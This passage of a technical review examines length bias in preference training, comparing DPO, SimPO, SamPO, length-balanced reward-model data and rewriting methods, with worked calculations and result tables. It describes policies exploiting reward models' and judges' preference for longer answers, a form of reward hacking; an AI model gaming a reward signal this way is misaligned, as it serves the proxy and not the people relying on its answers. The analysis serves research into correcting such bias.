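The added term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign because it accounts for part of the preference, leaving less for the policy to learn. With α = 0.01 and a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer, the term adds 0.5 to the gap, which lowers the pair's weight in the gradient at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

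With this term, answers were only slightly longer than before DPO training. When GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the chosen answers in the data, it preferred the regularised policies slightly more often than the standard ones on HH and slightly less often on TL;DR, but neither difference was statistically significant. Park and colleagues also compared policies with equal answer lengths, and the regularised ones won by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. In this comparison, the regularised policies had a small β and the standard ones had β = 0.5, so part of the gain probably comes from the weaker KL penalty.

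Over two epochs on HH, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as before training. The regularised run improved throughout and finished ahead, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias towards longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features. This is plausible, but they tested only one model size.

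To find the cause of the growth, they measured how implicit reward related to length. The relation was weak or absent on the training pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on answers sampled from the trained policies. They conclude that DPO is subject to the same out-of-distribution exploitation as ordinary RLHF.

Much of this correlation may arise simply because longer answers have more terms to sum. On a policy's own answers, the log-ratios are the terms of the KL penalty, and their sum tends to be larger for longer answers. The implicit reward therefore tends to grow with length on these answers, even if training had nothing to do with length. The correlation also appeared in the policies trained with the length term, as expected under this explanation. The doubling of answer length is better evidence of a length bias than the correlation.

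The implicit reward's correlation with length still causes problems when developers reuse the reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ranks a policy's new answers by implicit reward to create more preference pairs. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length penalty subtracted from the reward, they were on average 21 characters shorter.

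Lamparth and colleagues call length bias a "structural vulnerability" of DPO-like objectives. Besides the correlation, they cite an experiment with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and extends the best ones. With more than five candidates, summaries from a fixed DPO policy became drastically longer. The same happened with PPO, so this result is weak evidence of a fault specific to DPO.

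### SimPO's ablation

Meng and colleagues tested the division by length on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. They trained the base model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For the instruction-tuned model, they sampled five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, first adjusted for length and then unadjusted.

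| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1%, 12.5% | 26.8%, 24.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5%, 20.8% | 32.1%, 34.8% |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9%, 13.2% | 19.1%, 19.7% |

Without the division, the policies wrote long, repetitive text. This is strong evidence for averaging in SimPO but little evidence about DPO, because the last row uses summed log-probabilities with no reference model, whereas DPO sums log-ratios.

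SimPO did not reliably produce shorter answers than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO made the base model's answers 62% longer than before preference training, and SimPO made them 104% longer. Meng and colleagues cite SimPO's "consistently" higher win rate after length adjustment as evidence that it exploits length very little, but the instruction-tuned Mistral model in their table is an exception.

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) suggests that differences in answer length between methods depend on tuning. With each method's best 1% of settings, SimPO and length-normalised DPO both gave shorter answers than DPO, and SimPO's were the shortest. These differences began to disappear as the comparison included worse settings. Among the best 25% of settings, length-normalised DPO produced more very long answers than DPO did.

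### SamPO and later tests

SamPO, from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), randomly samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one has, and sums only their log-ratios. In the earlier example, A keeps all 100 tokens and its sum of +5, while B keeps 100 of its 200 tokens and has an expected sum of +4, so A now ranks higher.

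In expectation, SamPO multiplies each answer's average log-ratio by the length of the shorter answer. It therefore ranks answers as averaging does, apart from some sampling noise, but keeps the reward on roughly the scale of a sum. The paper also tests multiplying an average taken without sampling by the mean length of the two answers, and finds that this removes the length effect from the rewards about as well.

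Removing the length effect from the reward does not guarantee shorter answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) compares several methods on MultiPref, a human-annotated dataset, using models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. SamPO's policies wrote longer answers than DPO's, with length increases 38% larger for the smaller model and 7% larger for the 8-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that the labels still favour some long answers. If a rejected answer is too short, the update lowers the probability of stopping where it stopped, however the method combines the tokens' log-probabilities.

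In the same experiments, the length term of Park and colleagues removed 77% to 89% of DPO's length increase, but it overcorrected, and the policies then preferred the shorter answer in the affected pairs. This is a weakness of a fixed α, which the developer must match to the strength of the bias. The paper's own method learns the strength of its correction and removed fewer tokens. Its effect on quality is unclear, because at 8 billion parameters the judge ranked the methods in order of answer length.

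*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better results with a different correction, LD-DPO, which rewrites the likelihood to separate verbosity from other preferences. Outputs became 10% to 40% shorter, and performance improved.

### Does summing favour short or long answers?

Roitman writes that longer answers have lower log-probabilities, so summing log-probabilities can bias the loss towards short answers, and that standard DPO "implicitly penalizes verbosity". *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) claims the opposite, that DPO's implicit reward tends to rise with length and favours needlessly long answers.

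Roitman's premise is true of absolute log-probabilities, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same tokens. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are normally identical, so every log-ratio is zero and a 1,000-token answer has the same implicit reward as a 10-token answer. Any length bias in the reward must develop during training.

DPO's summed log-ratio can favour either shorter or longer answers, because the log-ratio of each token can be negative or positive. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of the two answers, and training can widen that gap while making both answers less likely. This is a form of likelihood displacement, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies. If most tokens in the training pairs have negative log-ratios, the sum favours shorter answers in those pairs. On answers that the policy samples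 itself, the expected log-ratios are positive, so the sum can favour longer ones.

Even a reward that initially favours short answers can train a policy to write long ones. In SimPO without division by length, with β = 0.1, no margin, and an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a 100-token answer has a reward of −5 and a 200-token answer has −10. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the model ranks the pair wrongly and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.993. If the shorter one is chosen, the weight is 0.007. Pairs with a longer chosen answer have almost 150 times as much weight, so the updates mainly make long answers more likely.

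Meng and colleagues describe this overcompensation, and their results fit it. After training without division by length, the reward ranked pairs wrongly when the chosen answer was shorter. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 with DPO and 0.34 with SimPO. DPO's value suggests that the reference model only partly corrects for length.

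Whether DPO lengthens answers in practice thus depends on the pairs as well as the formula. Park and colleagues' data had a small excess of longer chosen answers, and the stopping example shows how that could be enough to lengthen the policy's answers. They didn't test pairs in which the rejected answers are longer on average, which by the same algebra should push the policy towards shorter answers.

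### When averaging helps and when it creates a bias

Suppose an answer's summed log-ratio is δL + q, where δ is a constant log-ratio per token and q is a contribution from quality that does not grow with length. Dividing by L gives

δ + q / L

Averaging turns the length-dependent term δL into a constant, which cancels between two answers. Recent users of length-normalised DPO have this case in mind. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, averages the log-ratios because a summed reward gap "partly reflects length rather than quality". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does the same to remove the effect of length, while keeping the reference model.

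But averaging also divides q by length, which creates the same problem as dividing a reward model's score. Of two answers with equal q, the shorter one scores higher if q is positive, and the longer one if q is negative.

Averaging can also discard useful information when quality accumulates with length. If one explanation covers twice as many points as another in twice as many tokens, with the same log-ratio per token, its sum is twice as large but its average is the same. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) argues that averaging maximises the reward per token but sacrifices the total. In its experiments, adding length normalisation significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two tests of general assistance.

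The paper also points out that dividing by token count lowers the effective β, which complicates the comparison. *Limite 1B* uses β = 5, which after the division multiplies the summed log-ratio by 0.05 for a 100-token answer and by 0.005 for a 1,000-token answer. A fair test of averaging therefore has to retune β. SimPO's usual β of 2.0 to 2.5 is much larger than the 0.01 to 0.1 that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO, mainly because it multiplies an average rather than a sum.

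Another weakness of averaging without a reference model is that it rewards predictable text. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.6. Repeating it adds 100 easily predicted tokens, say at −0.05 each. The average rises to −0.325, so the padded answer has a higher SimPO reward. A reference model would predict the repetition almost as well, so the log-ratios of the repeated tokens would be near zero. SimPO's reward is β times the average log-probability, so its correlation of 0.34 is also a correlation between reward and length. Meng and colleagues found a similar correlation before preference training, so SimPO probably inherited it.

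Some calculations need averaged log-probabilities. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to prevent likelihood displacement by penalising changes in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers. If the summed log-probabilities are −50 for the shorter answer and −80 for the longer one, the shorter answer is about 10¹³ times as likely, and the longer one would have almost no effect on the penalty. The paper uses length-normalised probabilities so that both answers affect it.

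Averaging gives SimPO's gradient a factor of 1/L, which DPO's gradient lacks. GRPO's gradient has the same factor, and in both methods it creates a bias towards short good answers and long bad ones.

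## Balancing preference pairs by length

Developers can select preference pairs so that length no longer predicts which answer is chosen, instead of changing how an algorithm adds up log-probabilities.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, one of OpenAI's early RLHF projects, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To control length, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Their policies still learned to write longer summaries than the human ones, because annotators preferred them. To estimate how much the extra length helped, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, using the identity of each policy and the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, which represents equal lengths, the policies' estimated win rate against human summaries fell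 by about 5 percentage points, and the largest model still won about 65% of the time.

The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. Annotators edited summaries to improve them, and other annotators compared the edits with the originals. When an edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it above the original 89.2% of the time, and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When an edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 66.0% and 76.2% (62.6% and 76.4% in the paper's main text). Restricting the range of lengths had not removed the bias, since one summary could still be twice as long as another.

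### How often the longer answer wins

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues ran what appears to be the first systematic test of length-balanced reward-model training. They used Llama-7B, a small language model from Meta, and three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, human annotators chose between answers to general questions. In Stack, the chosen answer is the one with more upvotes on StackExchange. RLCD contains synthetic dialogues in which a language model wrote both answers and was told, for example, to be unhelpful when writing the rejected one.

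| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen answer is longer | Reward model's accuracy | Within-prompt correlation of reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 100,000 | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Always choosing the longer answer improves on chance accuracy by 44% to 50% as much as each reward model does. The correlations are still surprisingly high, and WebGPT has the highest one despite its small imbalance. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the length bonus. If a reward model has learned little else that distinguishes answers, even a small bonus accounts for most of the variation in its scores, and the low accuracy on WebGPT suggests that this happened there. *Loose lips sink ships* found a strong correlation in a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH dialogues, where chosen answers are only about 5% longer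 than rejected ones.

The preference for length depends on what the annotators were judging. Refusals, for example, are often both short and harmless. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers.

The link between length and preference varies across other preference datasets. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, draws on comparisons in which annotators preferred the longer response roughly 70% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines pairs in which chosen and rejected answers have similar average lengths, at 956 and 940 characters.

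Chosen and rejected answers can have the same average length even when the pairs are unbalanced. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer in 90 pairs and 180 tokens shorter in 10, the averages are equal, but the longer answer is chosen 90% of the time.

Filtering pairs by criteria other than length can also upset the balance. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) audits Human-155k, a dataset in which the chosen answer is shorter in 40.3% of pairs. The study used three established methods to rank the pairs by their estimated effect on the trained model, and kept the top 10% from each ranking. The chosen answer was shorter in 80.6% of the pairs kept with one method, 57.2% with another and 45.3% with the third. So a developer who balances a dataset and then filters it should check the balance again.

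### How much of the reward gain comes from length

PPO raised the average reward on all three datasets and made answers longer. To separate the two changes, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide. They measured the reward gain within each bucket and averaged these gains, weighting each by the number of answers in the bucket. They call the result the non-length reward gain.

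Suppose the policy writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average reward of 1. After PPO, it writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1. The mean reward has risen by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but the average within each length bucket has risen by only 0.1. Non-length gain is therefore about 14% of the total gain, and the rest comes from writing more long answers.

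| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Share of total | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

Standard PPO left little overlap between the old and new lengths on WebGPT and Stack, so few buckets contained enough old and new answers. The last column is useful because the lengths overlapped more with a KL penalty three times as strong. The shares were similar to those under standard PPO except on WebGPT, where the non-length share was larger but still small.

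Stack's higher share may reflect a limit on length rather than better learning, because the policy had little room to earn reward by writing more. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens when testing. Stack answers averaged 203 tokens before PPO and 257 afterwards, so nearly all of them must have reached the cap.

The measure also counts useful content as a length effect if adding it moves an answer into a higher bucket. One of the paper's WebGPT examples is a question about which mixture a magnet can separate. Before PPO, the policy chose paper and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then discussed each wrong option at length. A low non-length gain shows that reward and length rose together, but the added text isn't necessarily padding.

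### Training on length alone

If the learned reward models mostly reward length, a reward that measures nothing else should do about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with

R(y) = 1 − |L/T − 1|

where L is the answer's length and T is a target, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward peaks at the target and falls on both sides of it.

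They compared the resulting policies with the original model using AlpacaFarm, which simulates human judgements with 12 annotators built on OpenAI's models. The table gives win rates against the original model, followed by mean length in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58%, 230 | 58%, 257 | 63%, 94 |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56%, 118 | 59%, 252 | 64%, 98 |
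| Length-only reward without a KL penalty | 53%, 167 | 58%, 248 | 51%, 163 |
| Longest of eight answers from the original model | 48%, 141 | 57%, 249 | 52%, 117 |

The length-only reward came within two points of the learned reward model on every dataset. However, the simulated judges weren't simply counting words, because on WebGPT and RLCD the other two methods produced longer answers than the length-only reward with its KL penalty but did worse with the judges.

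Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, because repetitive text is unlikely under the original model, so the policy lengthens its answers with more description instead. The results from training without the penalty are consistent with this. Another possibility is that the length-only reward mainly eliminated very short answers, which receive the lowest reward, and that these were often poor. Either way, the learned reward models added little that the judges could detect on these datasets.

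### The balancing procedure

Singhal and colleagues first tried to control length during PPO. They rescaled rewards, strengthened the KL penalty, and subtracted a penalty for length, but the length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. They also replaced long answers in each batch with randomly sampled ones, which worked on WebGPT but failed on the other two datasets. Wherever training succeeded, answers still became longer than before PPO, so the researchers turned to the preference pairs.

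Their balancing algorithm has four steps:

1. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's length from the chosen answer's length.
2. Group the pairs into bins of 10 tokens according to this difference.
3. Match each bin with its opposite, for example pairs in which the chosen answer is about 20 tokens longer with pairs in which it is about 20 tokens shorter.
4. Discard pairs from the larger bin until both contain the same number.

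Suppose the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200. Balancing drops 100 of the 300, leaving 200 of each. Before balancing, the longer answer was chosen in 60% of pairs, so a reward model that uses only length could lower its loss by adding a bonus of 0.405 to the longer answer's score. After balancing, the same bonus raises the loss from 0.693 to 0.714, and the loss is lowest when the model scores both answers equally.

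Even if longer and shorter answers are chosen equally often, a reward model can still lower its loss by favouring length. Suppose the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one in half the pairs and 10 tokens shorter in the other half. A bonus of 0.01 per token lowers the average loss to 0.436, because it reduces the loss on the pairs with large differences far more than it raises the loss on the pairs with small ones.

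### Results with balanced pairs

The table shows each reward model's accuracy and within-prompt correlation before and after balancing. It then gives the mean length of the answers after PPO with the balanced reward model, and how often the simulated judges preferred them to answers from standard PPO.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Correlation | Mean length after PPO | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
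| WebGPT | 61.5% to 52.6% | 0.72 to −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| Stack | 70% to 61.9% | 0.55 to −0.09 | 148 tokens | 57% |
| RLCD | 80% to 73.1% | 0.67 to 0.62 | 82 tokens | 44% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left the reward model with an accuracy of 52.6%, only two standard errors above chance on about 1,600 test pairs. The model had apparently learned little apart from length, or at least could not learn much else from about 18,000 noisy comparisons.

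The results on Stack were the encouraging ones. The correlation disappeared, accuracy stayed well above chance, and PPO produced answers that were shorter than before training and better than those from standard PPO. If the simulated judges favour long answers, this result is more convincing. However, standard PPO's answers were reaching the 256-token cap, and some probably stopped mid-sentence. The shorter answers may have been rated higher partly because they were complete.

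On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. Answers were 12 tokens shorter than with standard PPO, but the judges more often preferred the standard PPO answers. The shorter answers may still have been better than the original model's, which won only 37% of comparisons with standard PPO.

Lost data can explain only a small part of the lower accuracy. If the longer answer is preferred in a fraction p of the pairs, balancing must discard at least a fraction 2p − 1 of them, which is about 11% for WebGPT, 19% for Stack and 26% for RLCD. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised a summarisation reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, losing a quarter of the data would lower accuracy by about half a point, but the actual drop was seven to nine points.

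The test set is a more likely cause, because the held-out pairs presumably have the same imbalance as the training data, so favouring long answers helps on both. A model that stops favouring them loses accuracy even if it judges quality as well as before. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* avoids this problem by reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. A model biased towards long answers gains accuracy on the first group and loses it on the second.

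As was common at the time, the experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. Reward models based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were only slightly more accurate, but this comparison did not include balancing. The significance tests resample the 500 test prompts, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

### Random re-pairing and truncation

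Singhal and colleagues compared balancing with two other changes to the pairs. One was random re-pairing, which adds 25% more pairs made from existing answers. In each new pair, the winner is the prompt's own rejected answer, and the loser is an answer that annotators chose for another prompt. For example, the rejected answer to the magnet question would be preferred to a good answer about why adults don't roll out of bed. This trains the reward model to favour answers that fit the prompt. It should also offset some of the length imbalance, because chosen answers tend to be longer and are the losers in these pairs.

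The other change is confidence-based truncation, which the researchers tried because they suspected that easy examples corrupt training. They trained one reward model and measured its confidence on each pair by how far it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. They then trained a second model on the roughly half of the data where this confidence was low.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Correlation | Mean length after PPO | Win rate against standard PPO |
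|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, re-pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT, truncation | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack, re-pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack, truncation | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD, re-pairing | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD, truncation | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Re-pairing was the only method that lowered the correlation without reducing accuracy. On Stack, it matched balancing in the judges' evaluations, even though its answers still averaged 256 tokens. A better reward model can therefore improve answers without shortening them, and balancing's success on Stack may be partly due to features other than length.

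The within-prompt correlation poorly predicted how long the answers would become. On RLCD, re-pairing gave the lowest correlation and the longest answers, while balancing gave a correlation of 0.62 and the shortest answers. One reason is that the correlation is measured on answers from the original model, whereas PPO moves the policy towards answers that the original model rarely produces.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) extends re-pairing. The method combines a prompt's own two answers with two answers from each of two other prompts, which gives 15 possible pairs. The original pair keeps the annotators' label. In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own answers is labelled as preferred over an answer to another prompt. In the remaining six, neither answer belongs to the prompt, so the pair is labelled a tie regardless of length.

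With Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, the method raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 80.61% to 84.15%. A policy trained by DPO on pairs labelled with the new reward model won 52.49% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, up from 33.46%. These gains are large, but they can't be attributed to length alone because the method also targets formatting and stock phrases.

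The paper also claims to prove that training on these pairs removes any causal effect of features such as length on the predicted preference. This claim is too strong because the original pairs remain in the data. If annotators favoured the longer answer in those pairs, a reward model can learn to check relevance first and then choose the longer of two relevant answers. That rule is consistent with the ties and with every added pair in which only one answer is relevant.

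### Why a length preference can survive balancing

To look for an explanation in how reward models learn, Singhal and colleagues trained models for five epochs and recorded their confidence on each pair, averaged over all epochs except the first. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so the models had learned little from them. For the rest, confidence was closely related to length. The chosen answer was usually longer when the model was confident and right, and usually shorter when it was confident and wrong.

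Any reward model that scores mostly by length would show this pattern. If the model gives 0.01 points per token, a pair has a confidence of +1 when the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and −1 when it is 100 tokens shorter. The plots are therefore good evidence that these models depended on length, but they don't show why.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased examples dominates training. Their truncation experiment is evidence that this isn't the full explanation. After they removed the pairs on which the model was most confident, the correlation with length was still 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD. The model seems to have learned the length preference from the harder pairs as well.

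These analyses used the original data. If a correlation with length survives in balanced data, the most likely reason is that other features act as proxies for length. RLCD's chosen answers come from a model prompted to be helpful, so they probably contain more detail and suggestions. Balancing stops length from predicting which answer is chosen, but detail may still predict it. A reward model that learns to reward detail will then score longer answers higher whenever the policy's more detailed answers are also longer. If the detail is useful, a correlation of 0.62 is not necessarily a fault.

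When longer answers tend to contain more useful content, balancing can instead create a bias against length. Suppose annotators have no length bias, and the longer answer contains more useful content in half of 500 pairs. It wins 175 of those 250 pairs. In the other 250, the answers are equally useful and the longer one wins 125. The longer answer therefore wins 300 pairs in total, and balancing drops 100 of them to match the 200 that the shorter answer wins.

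| Longer answer's content | Wins before balancing | Wins after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| More useful | 175 of 250 (70%) | 117 of 192 (61%) |
| Equally useful | 125 of 250 (50%) | 83 of 208 (40%) |

Balancing makes the longer answer win half of all pairs. But a reward model that can identify useful content will learn to score the shorter of two equally useful answers higher, although the annotators had no such preference. The negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack could result from this, but they are small enough to have other causes.

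Balancing preference pairs by length can also create an imbalance in another property, such as annotator agreement. *JudgeSense* balances its test items in the same way, and in an early version, annotators were unanimous on 16% of the items in one group and 54% in another group matched on length. A judge that handled close calls well would therefore have appeared to have a length bias. The same mismatch in training data would give a reward model clear examples of wins by one kind of answer, long or short, and noisy examples of wins by the other.

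### Later uses of balancing

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, used almost the same algorithm on 221,866 human comparisons for a deployed chat service. As they point out, narrower bins remove more of the bias, but they also discard more of the data. If a bin and its opposite together hold 400 pairs, and each pair is equally likely to fall in either, balancing discards about 16 pairs on average, or 4%. If they hold only four pairs, it discards 1.5 on average, or 38%.

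The researchers report that balancing did not eliminate every bias, and they did not train an unbalanced reward model for comparison. Their results mainly show how much the final length depends on the training method. PPO shortened the 6-billion-parameter model's answers from 255 tokens to 237, while DPO, trained on pairs built with a reward model's scores, lengthened them to 428. With the 32-billion-parameter model, PPO lengthened answers from 306 tokens to 380, and DPO lengthened them to 411. Since DPO learns from whole pairs, it could have produced longer answers because the chosen answers were longer, even if the reward model that scored them had no length bias.

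*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) also balances its reward models' training data by length, but it adds a length penalty to their loss, so it does not test balancing alone.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's open language models, describes a simpler filter for DPO data. In many pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, and the large model wrote longer answers. In a fifth of these pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

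Capping the length difference between the two answers in a pair limits how much a policy can gain from a small log-ratio on every token. The same per-token log-ratio changes DPO's reward gap less than a fifth as much when the answers differ by 100 tokens as when they differ by 564. A cap does not balance the pairs, however, because the longer answer could still be preferred in every pair.

After DPO with the cap, the model gave much shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics benchmarks, but the developers preferred it in informal tests. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the cap performed better overall than the one that had scored higher after DPO, and it improved more steadily on most benchmarks during training. The developers suggest that, at 7 billion parameters, the model with shorter answers made better use of the limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. If so, its advantage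 could shrink with a larger limit.

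## Constructing pairs that vary only length or only content

Balancing can only use the answers already in a dataset, and two answers of different lengths usually differ in content too. Some researchers therefore construct new pairs. If a rewrite changes only an answer's length, any change in its score must come from length.

### Rewriting answers with GPT-4o-mini

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, started from RLHFlow, a public collection of 699,000 preference pairs. They sorted answers into five length bins, from "very short" (up to 41 tokens) to "very long" (377 or more). They kept pairs in which the preferred answer was one to three bins longer than the other, and sampled 50,000 of them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote the answers in two ways:

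- Content-fixed rewrites change the length and keep the meaning. GPT-4o-mini adds or removes filler, redundant phrases and repeated points, or it paraphrases, summarises or reformats the answer. The target is the length bin of the other answer in the pair.
- Length-fixed rewrites stay in the same bin and change the content. GPT-4o-mini drops details, elaborates, replaces facts, or turns figurative statements into literal ones and vice versa.

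This process produced about 474,000 content-fixed and 471,000 length-fixed pairs. A token count is enough to check length. To check meaning, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether two answers are equivalent.

The classifier's training labels came from the rewriting instructions, with every content-fixed pair labelled equivalent and every length-fixed pair labelled different. The classifier then filtered the same data, removing less than 0.5% of the content-fixed pairs and about 1% of the length-fixed ones. These low rates are good evidence that the two kinds of pair are easy to tell apart, but not that the content-fixed rewrites keep the meaning. If GPT-4o-mini often dropped facts when it shortened an answer, the classifier would have learned to call such pairs equivalent.

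### Labels and loss

Kim and colleagues discarded the original labels and used a reference reward model, rather than people, to score the answers. Suppose the model scores the longer answer A above the shorter answer B. The preference flips if B scores above A′, which has A's content at B's length, or if B′, which has B's content at A's length, scores above A. The researchers called a pair length-biased if more than half of the rewrites that changed length but kept content caused a flip. By this definition, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were length-biased.

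Each flipped comparison from these pairs became a training pair, with the new winner as the chosen answer. The researchers also added the matching length-fixed rewrites, always with the original answer as chosen and the rewrite as rejected. Removing duplicates left 412,286 training pairs, roughly half of each kind.

The labels on the flipped pairs are questionable. The reference reward model was OpenLLaMA-3B, which the paper elsewhere describes as an unaligned base model. Unless the researchers first trained it on preferences, its scores would be a poor measure of quality. Even with a good reward model, a flip shows only that the model's choice depended on length. The original data labelled A as the better answer, and if A was better because of its content, the new label is wrong.

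Both kinds of pair enter the same loss:

max(0, 0.5 − R(x, chosen) + R(x, rejected))

If the chosen answer leads by 0.2, the loss is 0.3, and if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.5. Once it leads by 0.5 or more, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training.

### One prompt in both kinds of pair

Take the prompt "Why does bread rise?" and two answers:

- A (46 words): "That is a great question, and many home bakers have wondered about it! Bread rises because of the yeast. Yeast is a very important ingredient, and it is what makes the dough get bigger. Without any yeast in it, the dough would simply not get bigger."
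- B (18 words): "Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles."

Suppose the reference reward model scores A higher because it is longer. The two constructions could then produce these training pairs:

| Rewrite | Text | Training pair |
|---|---|---|
| A′, A's content at B's length | "Bread rises because of yeast, the ingredient that makes the dough get bigger." | B chosen over A′, if B scores higher |
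| B′, B's content at A's length | "It helps to look at what happens inside the dough. Yeast feeds on the sugar in the dough. As it feeds, it gives off a gas, carbon dioxide. The gluten in the dough then traps this gas, and the trapped gas forms bubbles that make bread rise." | B′ chosen over A, if B′ scores higher |
| B″, new content at B's length | "Yeast feeds on salt in the dough and gives off oxygen, which the butter traps as bubbles." | B chosen over B″ |

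A reward model trained only on length-fixed pairs, such as B and B″, can learn to penalise wrong or missing facts. It can also learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's writing, because the rewrite always loses. In flipped pairs, the content of the originally shorter answer wins whenever the reference model first chose the longer one. If shorter answers tend to make fewer points, a reward model trained only on flipped pairs can learn to favour answers with less content. Length-fixed pairs counteract this because answers with missing details lose in them.

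Neither kind directly removes a length bonus that a reward model already has. Suppose a score is q + bL, where q is quality, L is length and b is the bonus per token. The gap in a pair is

q_chosen − q_rejected + b(L_chosen − L_rejected)

Both answers in every training pair have about the same length, so the last term is close to zero and the loss is nearly the same for any b. Only a pair such as A and A′, with the same content at different lengths, could push b toward zero. Kim and colleagues treat A and A′ as equally good, but they don't train on that comparison. They expect repeated training on equal-length pairs to weaken the influence of length, but this algebra gives no reason why it should. The cancellation is also imperfect, since two answers in the second-longest bin can differ by more than 170 tokens. A new reward model trained only on these pairs is unlikely to acquire a length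 bonus, but a model that already has one may well keep it.

### Results for the reward models

Kim and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B on the new pairs. They also retrained an existing reward model built on the same base model, once by updating all its weights and once with LoRA. For comparison, they reimplemented ODIN, a method that separates length from quality inside the reward model. The table gives average accuracy on two versions of RewardBench and accuracy on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred an answer at least two bins shorter.

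| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 29.3% | 24.9% |
| Existing model, all weights retrained | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |
| Existing model, LoRA | 49.7% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 27.8% | 50.8% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% |

(The paper prints 25.0% as the existing model's average on RewardBench 2, but its five category scores average 29.3%, the highest of the five models.)

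The LoRA result is consistent with the algebra. The existing length bias remained after LoRA training, whereas training all the weights on almost the same data seemed to remove it.

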